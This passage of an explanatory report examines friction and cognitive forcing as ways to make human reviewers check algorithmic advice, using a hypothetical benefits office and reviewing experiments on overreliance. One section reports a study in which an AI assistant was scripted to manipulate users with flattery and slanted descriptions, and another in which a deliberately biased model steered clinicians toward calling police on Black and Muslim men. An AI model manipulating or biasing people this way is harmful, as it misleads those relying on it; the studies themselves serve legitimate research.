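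### What opponents of friction have to show

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, say that officials should ask which will work better for a particular task, people or software, without expecting either to be perfect. For friction, the answer depends on the cases in which the decision aid and the slowed reviewer disagree. Where they agree, the outcome is the same whoever decides. Where they disagree on a yes-or-no question with a known answer, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which the slowed reviewer overrides the aid, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the aid was right. Then:

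reviewer's accuracy − aid's accuracy = *d*(1 − 2*q*)

The aid is more accurate than the person using it whenever *q*, the share of overridden cases in which the aid was right, is above one half. The studies that followed Meehl's can't be used to estimate *q*, because their experts worked without the formula's advice. In the invented table, the slowed caseworker overrode the model 24 times, and the model had been right in 10 of those cases. *q* is therefore about 42%, and the caseworker is more accurate than the model, at 84% compared with 80%.

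This supports keeping the caseworker but doesn't yet justify slowing them down, because the caseworker also scored 84% without friction. Accuracy could justify the extra time only if more than half of the overrides that friction added were right, and in the table only half were.

Opponents of friction also need to show that the aid's mistakes do not fall mainly on certain groups. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claimants work regular hours and 100 work irregular hours. The aid makes mistakes on 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, for a total of 75. A caseworker slowed by friction makes mistakes on 8% of each group, for a total of 80. The aid makes fewer mistakes overall, but it is six times as likely to be wrong about a claimant with irregular hours as about one with regular hours.

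Sunstein acknowledges that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, for instance when they learn from discriminatory decisions, but thinks that well-built ones could help to eliminate it. A model's consistency makes discrimination easier to find and correct, provided that someone compares error rates between groups. Until someone does, that consistency makes things worse for the people affected, because another caseworker may correctly judge a claimant whom the first misjudged, while the model will flag the claimant every time they apply with the same facts.

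## Two other views: friction on some decisions only, or reform of the institution

Selective friction adds effort to only some claims, such as those where the model's prediction is uncertain or the decision can't be undone. Fewer interruptions take less time, and caseworkers may be more likely to keep reading them. Other critics think this argument starts too late, because the agency has already bought the model and left the caseworker to make it safe. They want to change how agencies decide whether to use such tools.

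### Friction where the model is uncertain

Many models calculate a probability before giving an answer. In the benefits office, let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that a claim is ineligible. If the screen shows a red flag whenever *p* is above 0.5, a claim at 0.51 looks the same to the caseworker as a claim at 0.99. Sargeant and colleagues examine a rule that separates them. They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a yes-or-no prediction it is:

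H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. The organisation picks a threshold, and the software intervenes whenever entropy is at or above it. With a threshold of 0.8, the software intervenes on every prediction with *p* between about 0.24 and 0.76.

| Probability that the claim is ineligible (*p*) | Model's advice | Entropy H(*p*) | Uncertain at a threshold of 0.8? |
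|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Pay | 0.29 | No |
| 0.20 | Pay | 0.72 | No |
| 0.30 | Pay | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.60 | Suspend | 0.97 | Yes |
| 0.90 | Suspend | 0.47 | No |

With only two possible answers, a simple range of probabilities could replace the formula. The choice of threshold matters much more. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 widens the range to about 0.11–0.89, which could mean interrupting the caseworker on many more claims. Sargeant and colleagues leave that choice to each organisation.

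Suppose the model assigns its answers a 95% probability of being right on 800 of 1,000 claims, and a 65% probability on the other 200. If those probabilities are accurate, the model makes 40 mistakes on the 800 claims and 70 on the 200. A caseworker who takes extra care over only the 200 uncertain claims could catch up to 70 of the 110 mistakes while slowing down on a fifth of the work.

The other 40 mistakes come with no warning because the model's confidence in them is high, and this is the main weakness of adding friction only when the model is uncertain. The approach may even make these mistakes harder to catch, since a caseworker could take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe.

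The example also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it rates as 95% likely are right. Sargeant and colleagues point out that neural networks can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and that a model can be well calibrated for the population as a whole but not for a particular group. Suppose the model rates its answers for claimants with irregular hours as 95% likely, but only 80% of those answers are right. One in five will then be wrong without any warning, so the people the model serves worst could get the least protection.

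### Showing an uncertain prediction or hiding it

When a prediction is uncertain, the software can hide it and leave the caseworker to decide alone. Sargeant and colleagues call this selective abstention. In what they call selective friction, the software shows the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. The flag is a mild form of friction because the caseworker can click past it.

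Hiding the prediction makes sense if people decide uncertain cases better without it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt this for their two case studies, lending and predictions of reoffending, because a loan officer or a judge cannot predict the future any better than the model can. The assumption is more plausible in a benefits office, where a caseworker can check present facts, for example by phoning a landlord to ask whether a claimant pays rent.

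Both designs can burden groups that are under-represented in the training data. Past discrimination in lending, for example, has left some applicants with thin or patchy credit histories, so a model's predictions about them tend to be more uncertain. In the earlier example of 900 claimants with regular hours and 100 with irregular hours, suppose the model is uncertain about 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. The software then picks out 90 claims from the first group and 40 from the second. People with irregular hours make up a tenth of all claimants but almost a third of the uncertain cases.

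If the office hides the predictions, those claimants may wait longer, and their outcome depends more on which caseworker they get. If it shows yellow flags, some caseworkers may respond to the doubt by refusing the claim. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the model leans towards approval, but the reviewer sees the warning and turns down someone who might have got the loan without the friction.

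The legal question is whether either design breaks Britain's Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and it can almost never be justified. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to count, because entropy also depends on things like data quality and sample size. A claim of indirect discrimination is more likely. The claimant would have to show that a neutral rule, here the threshold, puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Irregular hours are not a protected characteristic, but a claimant might show that the rule mostly affected women. The organisation could defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing mistaken refusals.

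Sargeant and colleagues consider the yellow flag safer on both points. Hiding predictions sends some people through a slower and less consistent process, which they regard as a disadvantage in itself. The organisation would also struggle to show that hiding them was necessary, since it could have recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups or used a warning. With yellow flags, everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer has more information, so a claimant would need evidence that the flags had led to worse outcomes.

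That advantage seems to depend on the flag being mild. If the office made every flagged claim wait a day or go to a second reviewer, the people it flagged most often would again face a slower process. The legal argument is therefore strongest for mild friction, which is also the easiest to ignore.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before and while they use a tool. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Before buying a model, a benefits office would probably need to ask the supplier how well it is calibrated for different groups.

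Sargeant and colleagues also recommend logging each prediction's entropy, whether a warning appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. These records could reveal whether yellow flags lead to more refusals for some groups. The researchers leave open whether the flags improve decisions, and note that people often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty.

### Friction that depends on the consequences

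An office can also decide when to add friction based on how a decision would affect someone. This has the advantage of covering confident errors too.

One option is to slow down decisions that are hard to reverse. Canadian federal agencies already consider reversibility when they assess automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The Secretariat distinguishes impact levels by how reversible the effects are and how long they last, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The level determines which safeguards an agency must adopt.

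Canada's questionnaire gives one level to a whole system, but an office could rate single decisions the same way. However, the same decision can be reversible for one household and not for another. A claimant with savings can wait while the office corrects a wrongful suspension and pays the missing rent, but a claimant without savings may lose their home first. The office would need to know who has savings to tell which suspensions to slow down.

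Another option is to add friction only to adverse decisions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2022) uses software to help sort visitor visa applications from abroad, but the software never recommends a refusal, and only an officer can refuse an application. By contrast, the department can fully automate the approval of some types of application, according to the Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

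In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid. AllotNet is a small model that ranks households when there isn't enough money to help all of them. The system "may build a queue for human review", but it may not reject anyone on its own. A person works through the queue and can veto the model's suggestions or change how much weight it gives to different criteria. Nowak has trained the model only on an artificial population, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works in practice.

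In the benefits office, this approach would reverse the original screen. Paying a claim would take one click, and suspending it would require the caseworker to read the file. That would probably lead to fewer wrongful suspensions and more wrongful payments. But it isn't always clear which decision is adverse. If child protection staff decide not to investigate a family, the parents may be relieved while the child remains in danger.

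A ban on automated refusals can also leave much of the decision to the software. A household at the bottom of an aid queue may get nothing without anyone rejecting it. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to rank households and missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. Critics have a similar complaint about Canadian visas. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a University of Toronto study that says automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Applicants often can't tell whether the sorting affected them. If software quickly approves the easy cases, an officer may also treat the rest as suspect just because the software didn't approve them.

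### Support that learns when to interrupt

Software could also learn from experience when to interrupt someone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using a task in which people chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. They first recorded the choices 142 participants made with no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation that appeared only if they clicked.

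The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a method for learning which actions earn the most reward, to find the best kind of help for each situation. The situations differed in the topic, how much the participant knew, whether the AI was right, and the participant's need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking).

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose more accurately with the adaptive support than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, those with a low need for cognition got 77% of answers right with the adaptive support, compared with 73% for the AI alone. The software had mostly learned to show advice when the AI was right, and to hide it or put it behind a click when the AI was wrong. Even one click made a large difference to some people. When help was available on request, participants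 with a low need for cognition asked for it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

But the researchers had told the software whether the AI was right. They did this to simplify the experiment and acknowledge that it isn't realistic, since an office that knew when its model was wrong would hardly need a caseworker to check it. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of uncertainty, so it would again let through errors where that estimate was low. The results therefore show what adaptive support could achieve with nearly perfect information, on a task much less serious than deciding about someone's rent.

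Adaptive support creates other problems for an office. Sargeant and colleagues consider hiding uncertain advice the legally riskier design. Adapting the screen to each caseworker's personality would also make a claimant's treatment depend even more on who opens the file. Buçinca and colleagues had less success in helping people learn, so adaptive support is not yet a dependable way to preserve reviewers' skill. The version designed for learning beat the version designed for accuracy only in the smaller experiment, and only among participants with a low need for cognition.

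### Making agencies prove that oversight works

All these designs rest on the assumption that the office should be using the model. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that governments accept this too easily. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they call for, and Green concludes from earlier research that people usually can't do it reliably. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

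Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges, when sentencing defendants, to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Judges had to use their own discretion, and every COMPAS report had to carry written warnings about the tool's limits. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

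Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough for judges to see at all. Sargeant and colleagues add that the warnings probably did little to make judges sceptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate such tools and tend to stay close to a score once they have seen it.

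Oversight can also let agencies take credit for a tool while avoiding blame for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers got. When people raised concerns, the service called it only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the police leadership and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

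Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it. They would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited however accurate the software became. For the rest, the tool's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy tool could make most decisions that follow clear rules, such as checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit. Decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as whether to excuse a missed deadline, would never involve an untrustworthy tool. In cases between these two, people would decide without the tool unless research shows that it helps them.

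An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would also have to show that the reviewers could do the job. It would test the arrangement in a laboratory, usually with members of the public first and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff used the tool, for instance by checking whether overrides differed by race.

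Such testing would be slow and expensive, and an agency might have to repeat it whenever the supplier updated the model. A caseworker who does well in a laboratory may do worse with forty claims waiting, although monitoring could reveal that. Opponents of friction would also object to the burden of proof. In doubtful cases, Green's default is to leave the decision to people without a model, but research since Meehl suggests that people often predict less accurately than a formula. An agency that waits for proof may keep making more mistakes in the meantime.

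### The moral crumple zone

The Detroit officers may have been caught in a moral crumple zone, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in several accidents. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the critical cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident.

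Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confused response. The plane's design had contributed to that confusion, because the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme and restarted whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus also knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

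Elish doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes, or that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and The New York Times blamed a "computer mistake". The technicians couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators seem more likely to become a moral crumple zone when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

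Elish studies public blame more than legal liability, and a wrongful suspension rarely makes the news the way a plane crash does. But if a caseworker has waited, confirmed and typed a reason, the office has a record of each moment when the caseworker could have noticed the problem. That record is fair evidence against someone who had the time and information to check the claim, but otherwise it mainly helps the office argue that the model wasn't at fault.

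### Why institutions still need a procedure

Even after an agency has justified its tool and a council has approved it, staff still have to review each claim using software whose design can't be completely neutral. The software shows its prediction either before or after they read the file, and it can make accepting the prediction easier or harder than rejecting it. Green notes that some agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override an algorithm. This makes it harder to disagree with the tool, whereas an agency worried about overreliance would want to make it harder to agree.

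Green accepts much of this reply. Green's proposal doesn't remove human oversight, and Green calls cognitive forcing a promising way to improve it. To show that its oversight works, an agency has to test a particular procedure, and the forms of friction are obvious candidates. The main disagreement is over what to do if none of them works. Green would then not let the agency combine the tool with human decisions, while someone who trusts the tool more than the reviewer might remove the reviewer. Green also warns that even perfect oversight wouldn't make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and could make that use harder to oppose.

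### The questions of fact

The four views differ partly over values, such as how much individual consideration a claimant deserves. They also depend on the answers to several factual questions:

- Do people make better decisions if they have to think before seeing the AI's advice, write down their reasons, consult a second reviewer or wait? Or do they just reject more of the advice, including the good advice?
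- Does vivid information about the affected person draw attention to relevant facts, or does it mostly encourage favouritism?
- When reviewers overrule the AI, are they usually right?
- Can a model's uncertainty identify most of its mistakes, including those about people who are under-represented in its data? Selective friction based on uncertainty depends on this.
- How much time does friction take, who has to wait as a result, and do reviewers still pay attention after months of seeing the same prompts?
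- Do procedures that work in experiments also work in busy offices? Green would make agencies produce evidence on this before they adopt a tool.

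## Does having to think first reduce errors?

So far, cognitive forcing has been better at getting people to reject bad advice than at making their decisions more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which researchers choose in advance when the AI will be wrong and count how often people follow its advice.

The method comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules such as excluding one alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes bias as an important source of diagnostic error that is hard to teach doctors about. That is one reason to build the correction into the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did, and applies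 the idea to AI advice. But while a doctor working alone has only a first impression to doubt, someone reviewing AI advice also has to judge a machine that is usually right, and the same steps could make them too suspicious of it.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants used lists of about ten options to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested answers and estimated the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the other meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

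In the ordinary version, participants saw the suggestion immediately, sometimes with a note on how confident the AI was. The researchers compared this with three forms of cognitive forcing. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first and then have the chance to revise it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, some participants did the task without AI.

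| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

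Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers on the meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on those meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the bad advice. Across all meals, forcing did not significantly change accuracy. Anyone who had accepted every ingredient the AI named would have scored 75%, well above either group.

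On average, accuracy rose from 8% to 27% on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but barely changed overall, so it must have fallen on the rest, from roughly 72% to 67%. Per 100 meals, making people think first prevented about five errors and caused about four. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and accuracy had changed by the same amounts, it would have prevented about one error and caused almost five. A benefits office with a very accurate model could therefore make its decisions worse by copying this design.

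The drop in overreliance also depends on what counts as following the AI. When the researchers counted the complete answer, both the ingredient and its replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. An office would want to know which one works, because a click takes a second and forming a first opinion on a claim might take several minutes.

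Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers recruited 260 people but excluded 49 for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Caseworkers have more training and more at stake, although they may not give the fortieth claim of the day much more attention than participants gave a photograph of a meal. Buçinca and colleagues expect the results to apply widely because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. Experts therefore probably overrely on AI too, but this is little evidence of how much having to think first would help them.

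### Mental health emergencies and X-rays

Results on more serious decisions have been less encouraging. Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Reports*, tested three forms of forcing with 373 participants, who made decisions about mental health emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report that none of the three reduced the influence of the biased advice.

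One possible reason is that the right answer was harder to find. In the meal experiment, anyone who looked again at the photograph could spot the ingredient the AI had missed. Someone judging whether a stranger in crisis might become violent can reread the description without finding anything that settles the question. Benefit claims involve both kinds of judgement. A caseworker can check whether the income data are out of date, but may have no way to check whether a claimant's account of a missed appointment is true.

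Cabitza and Natali's laboratory in Milan has tested forms of friction on orthopaedic doctors reading spinal X-rays. In the study mentioned earlier, 16 doctors diagnosed 18 cases each and then saw three similar past cases, two that supported their diagnosis and one that contradicted it. They changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. Eleven of the changes corrected a mistake and five introduced one, so the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 61 to 55. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The doctors might also have corrected some of these mistakes just by looking at the X-rays again. And because the software recommended no diagnosis, we can't tell from the study whether friction protects people from bad recommendations.

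In another of the laboratory's studies, 16 orthopaedic doctors did get a recommendation from the AI. They then saw two similar X-rays, one that the AI had classified correctly and one that it had got wrong, to make them consider how reliable it was on this kind of case. The doctors changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse, and some experienced doctors abandoned a correct answer. The overall fall in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. Still, this design could backfire, because reminding doctors that the AI makes mistakes gives them a reason to doubt its answer without showing whether that answer is wrong.

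### What people have to think about

Making people think first can also direct their attention to something specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would follow. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One set of questions covered the plan's assumptions, and another covered how the result would change if a key step were different.

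The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Giving people both sets may have been no better, or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that relied on staff feedback could choose the less effective design. In the benefits office, a question about assumptions might be "What must be true about the claimant's income for this flag to be correct?" It is uncertain whether such questions work as well for a single flag as for a multi-step plan.

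Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete it themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the partial version made people less likely to rely on wrong answers than no explanation did, but was less effective than showing the complete solution. Making people reconstruct missing information may be a poor use of their effort if the aim is to help them notice mistakes.

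Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a simpler measure, a warning. Their 150 participants chatted with an AI assistant to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the assistant to manipulate people at certain points, for example by flattering them or describing one option much more warmly than another. In some groups, when separate software detected manipulation, a cartoon dog next to the chat barked and participants saw a short message encouraging them to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to type a response before continuing.

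Without any intervention, participants chose the option that the assistant favoured 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% with the warning they could dismiss, a statistically significant difference. When they also had to type a response, it was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The experiment gives no sign that typing helped, though it also doesn't show that typing made the warning less effective. With only 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants could also type anything they liked, so the result is weak evidence about doctors who have to record a clinical reason.

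The warning did not make people noticeably better at identifying manipulation. The study's main measure was how often participants flagged suspicious messages, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. The fall in compliance was a secondary result, and it is not the same as a fall in overreliance, because the option the assistant favoured was not necessarily a bad one.

Even so, the experiment gives some support to mild selective friction, such as the yellow flags that Sargeant and colleagues prefer. A brief warning at the right moment may change what people do even if they can click past it, but the right moment is difficult to choose. The detection software agreed with the researchers' script on about 80% of messages, and a benefits office may have no comparable way to identify which red flags are wrong.

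### Descriptive and prescriptive advice

An office can also change the wording of the advice without adding a step. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Black or white and whether the summary indicated he was Muslim.

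Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias against Black or Muslim men. The others got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased, using just 2,000 short example sentences, to recommend the police much more often for these men. Some of them received the advice in prescriptive form, "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw a descriptive flag stating that the model had identified a risk of violence, or no flag if the model recommended medical help.

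With the prescriptive advice, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a call to about 40%. The corresponding ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. With descriptive flags from the same model, none of these differences was significant. A rough comparison of the published figures suggests that the wording clearly mattered for Muslim men, but that the difference it made for Black men could still be chance.

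Descriptive flags may have worked mainly by making the advice easier to ignore. Non-experts did not respond significantly to the flags, even those from an unbiased model. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent, but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Descriptive flags are useful when a model is biased, but they could also make reviewers miss good advice. The researchers measured bias, not whether each decision was correct, so the experiment can't show how much good advice would be missed.

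They also stated each man's race outright, and often mentioned religion directly, which may have made participants more cautious. Using a name or a photograph instead might have produced more bias, even without AI.

The red flag in the benefits office is already descriptive, because it reads "high risk" rather than "suspend this claim". But one click on "accept" suspends the payment, so a caseworker can't agree with the description without also suspending it. Adam and colleagues note that some courts' tools similarly turn risk scores into recommendations about release before trial. To benefit from descriptive wording, the office would probably have to make caseworkers agree or disagree with the flag and choose what to do in separate steps.

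### Why people follow bad advice

The usual explanation of cognitive forcing comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Deliberate thinking takes effort, so people mostly rely on the fast kind. According to the paper on the meal experiment, people form a general impression that the AI is competent and then follow its suggestions without evaluating each one. An explanation may strengthen that impression even when people don't read it, because they can take its presence as a sign of competence. Forcing interrupts this habit and gives people a chance to think deliberately.

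PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a newer version of this theory, which adds AI as a third system. Steven Shaw, one of the researchers behind it, says that people often let AI structure their thoughts and decisions. If so, a pause after the advice appears may come too late, because the reviewer already sees the case as the AI presented it. This would favour having reviewers decide before they see the advice.

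Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people follow bad advice when checking it does not seem worth the effort. The idea can be put in a simple form. Let *e* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *b* the benefit to the reviewer of catching a mistake, and *c* the cost of checking. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile when:

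*e* × *b* > *c*

The reviewer doesn't have to do this calculation consciously, only to respond to the benefits and drawbacks. To test whether people do, the researchers asked participants to find the correct one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted a route to explain its answer, and whenever the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

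In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes it reduced overreliance, because following the route was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow, and people who got them overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. When the software changed the colour of the route after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

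This account can also explain why forcing sometimes works. A person who has to decide first has already done much of the thinking needed to check the advice. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds can study the case without losing any more time. But the account also suggests that making advice easier to check could work better than slowing people down. The benefits office could show the income record behind a flag and highlight its date, which might even save time. This approach is limited because few mistakes about people are as obvious as a line through a wall.

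Under the formula, the problem could get worse as a model improves, because *e* falls and reviewers have less reason to check. In casework, *b* may also be small, since most of the benefit of catching a mistake goes to the claimant. A caseworker whose manager counts only closed cases may gain nothing from catching mistakes. The office could change that by giving staff credit for the mistakes they catch.

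Both explanations could be partly right, since an interruption might prompt people to think and also make thinking easier. They differ most when a case is hard to check. If people follow bad advice only out of habit, interrupting them should still help, but if checking is too difficult, they may think for longer and defer to the AI anyway. Vejandla and colleagues' result fits the second explanation somewhat better, although forcing could have failed in their experiment for other reasons.

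Deciding first may also make people favour advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's advice on triage, the sorting of patients by need, when it agreed with their own judgement. A caseworker who has already entered an opinion might likewise accept a flag that agrees with it and dismiss one that doesn't, even though the second could be more useful. Deciding first would then reduce overreliance but increase wrongful overrides. However, the 2021 meal paper cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own.

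### Need for cognition

Forcing helps some people more than others, possibly because they differ in need for cognition, or how much they like to think hard. In the meal experiment, the researchers split participants in half by their scores on this trait. They concluded that forcing mostly benefited the higher scorers, and warned that it could widen the gap between people with high and low need for cognition.

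The evidence that forcing helps higher scorers more is weaker than it first appears. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased the share of higher scorers who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29%, and the share of lower scorers almost as much, from 9% to 26%. A larger gap appeared only when participants also had to choose the best replacement. Higher scorers then improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while lower scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant. A significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

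Higher scorers also had more overreliance to reduce. When they saw the advice immediately, they accepted the wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for lower scorers. The gap arose because lower scorers more often chose a different wrong ingredient, not because they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Although higher scorers enjoy hard thinking, they liked and trusted the tool less with forcing, while lower scorers' ratings hardly changed.

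Later findings are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in Vejandla and colleagues' experiment, forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to affect how much explanations helped people with the hardest mazes, but did not find this. They found some sign of it on the medium mazes in an unplanned analysis.

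In the paper on exercise plans, Buçinca and colleagues cite early evidence that people with a high need for cognition are more likely to put effort into using complex software. A button that reveals the AI's advice could therefore affect some people differently from others. A caseworker who rarely clicked it would avoid overrelying on bad advice but would also miss good advice. An office that puts its model's advice behind a button should record how often each caseworker clicks it, and not assume that those who never do are thinking harder.

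### How much of the effect is attention

Jessica Hullman, who pointed out that interruptions help people who were not paying attention, suggests that the improvement from a simple interruption indicates how much of the problem was inattention. Researchers could use that improvement as a baseline to test whether a more elaborate design does anything beyond making people stop. Without this baseline, they may credit an explanation or a new display for an effect that any interruption would have had.

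The meal experiment is consistent with this concern, since simply making people wait 30 seconds did not produce significantly different results from making them decide first. Ghosh and colleagues found some evidence against it. They interrupted people with two sets of questions, and the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance more, so the content of an interruption seems to matter too.

Improving attention is still worthwhile if inattention costs someone their rent money. But a step that works mainly by surprising people may stop working once they get used to it. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

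A benefits office could test Hullman's question on old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. It would randomly assign caseworkers to the normal screen, a short pause, or a specific question such as how old the income data are. It would then count the wrong flags they accepted and the right flags they rejected. If the pause worked as well as the question, inattention was probably the main problem, and shorter shifts or fewer claims per person might solve it without changing the software.

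## Do written reasons improve decisions?

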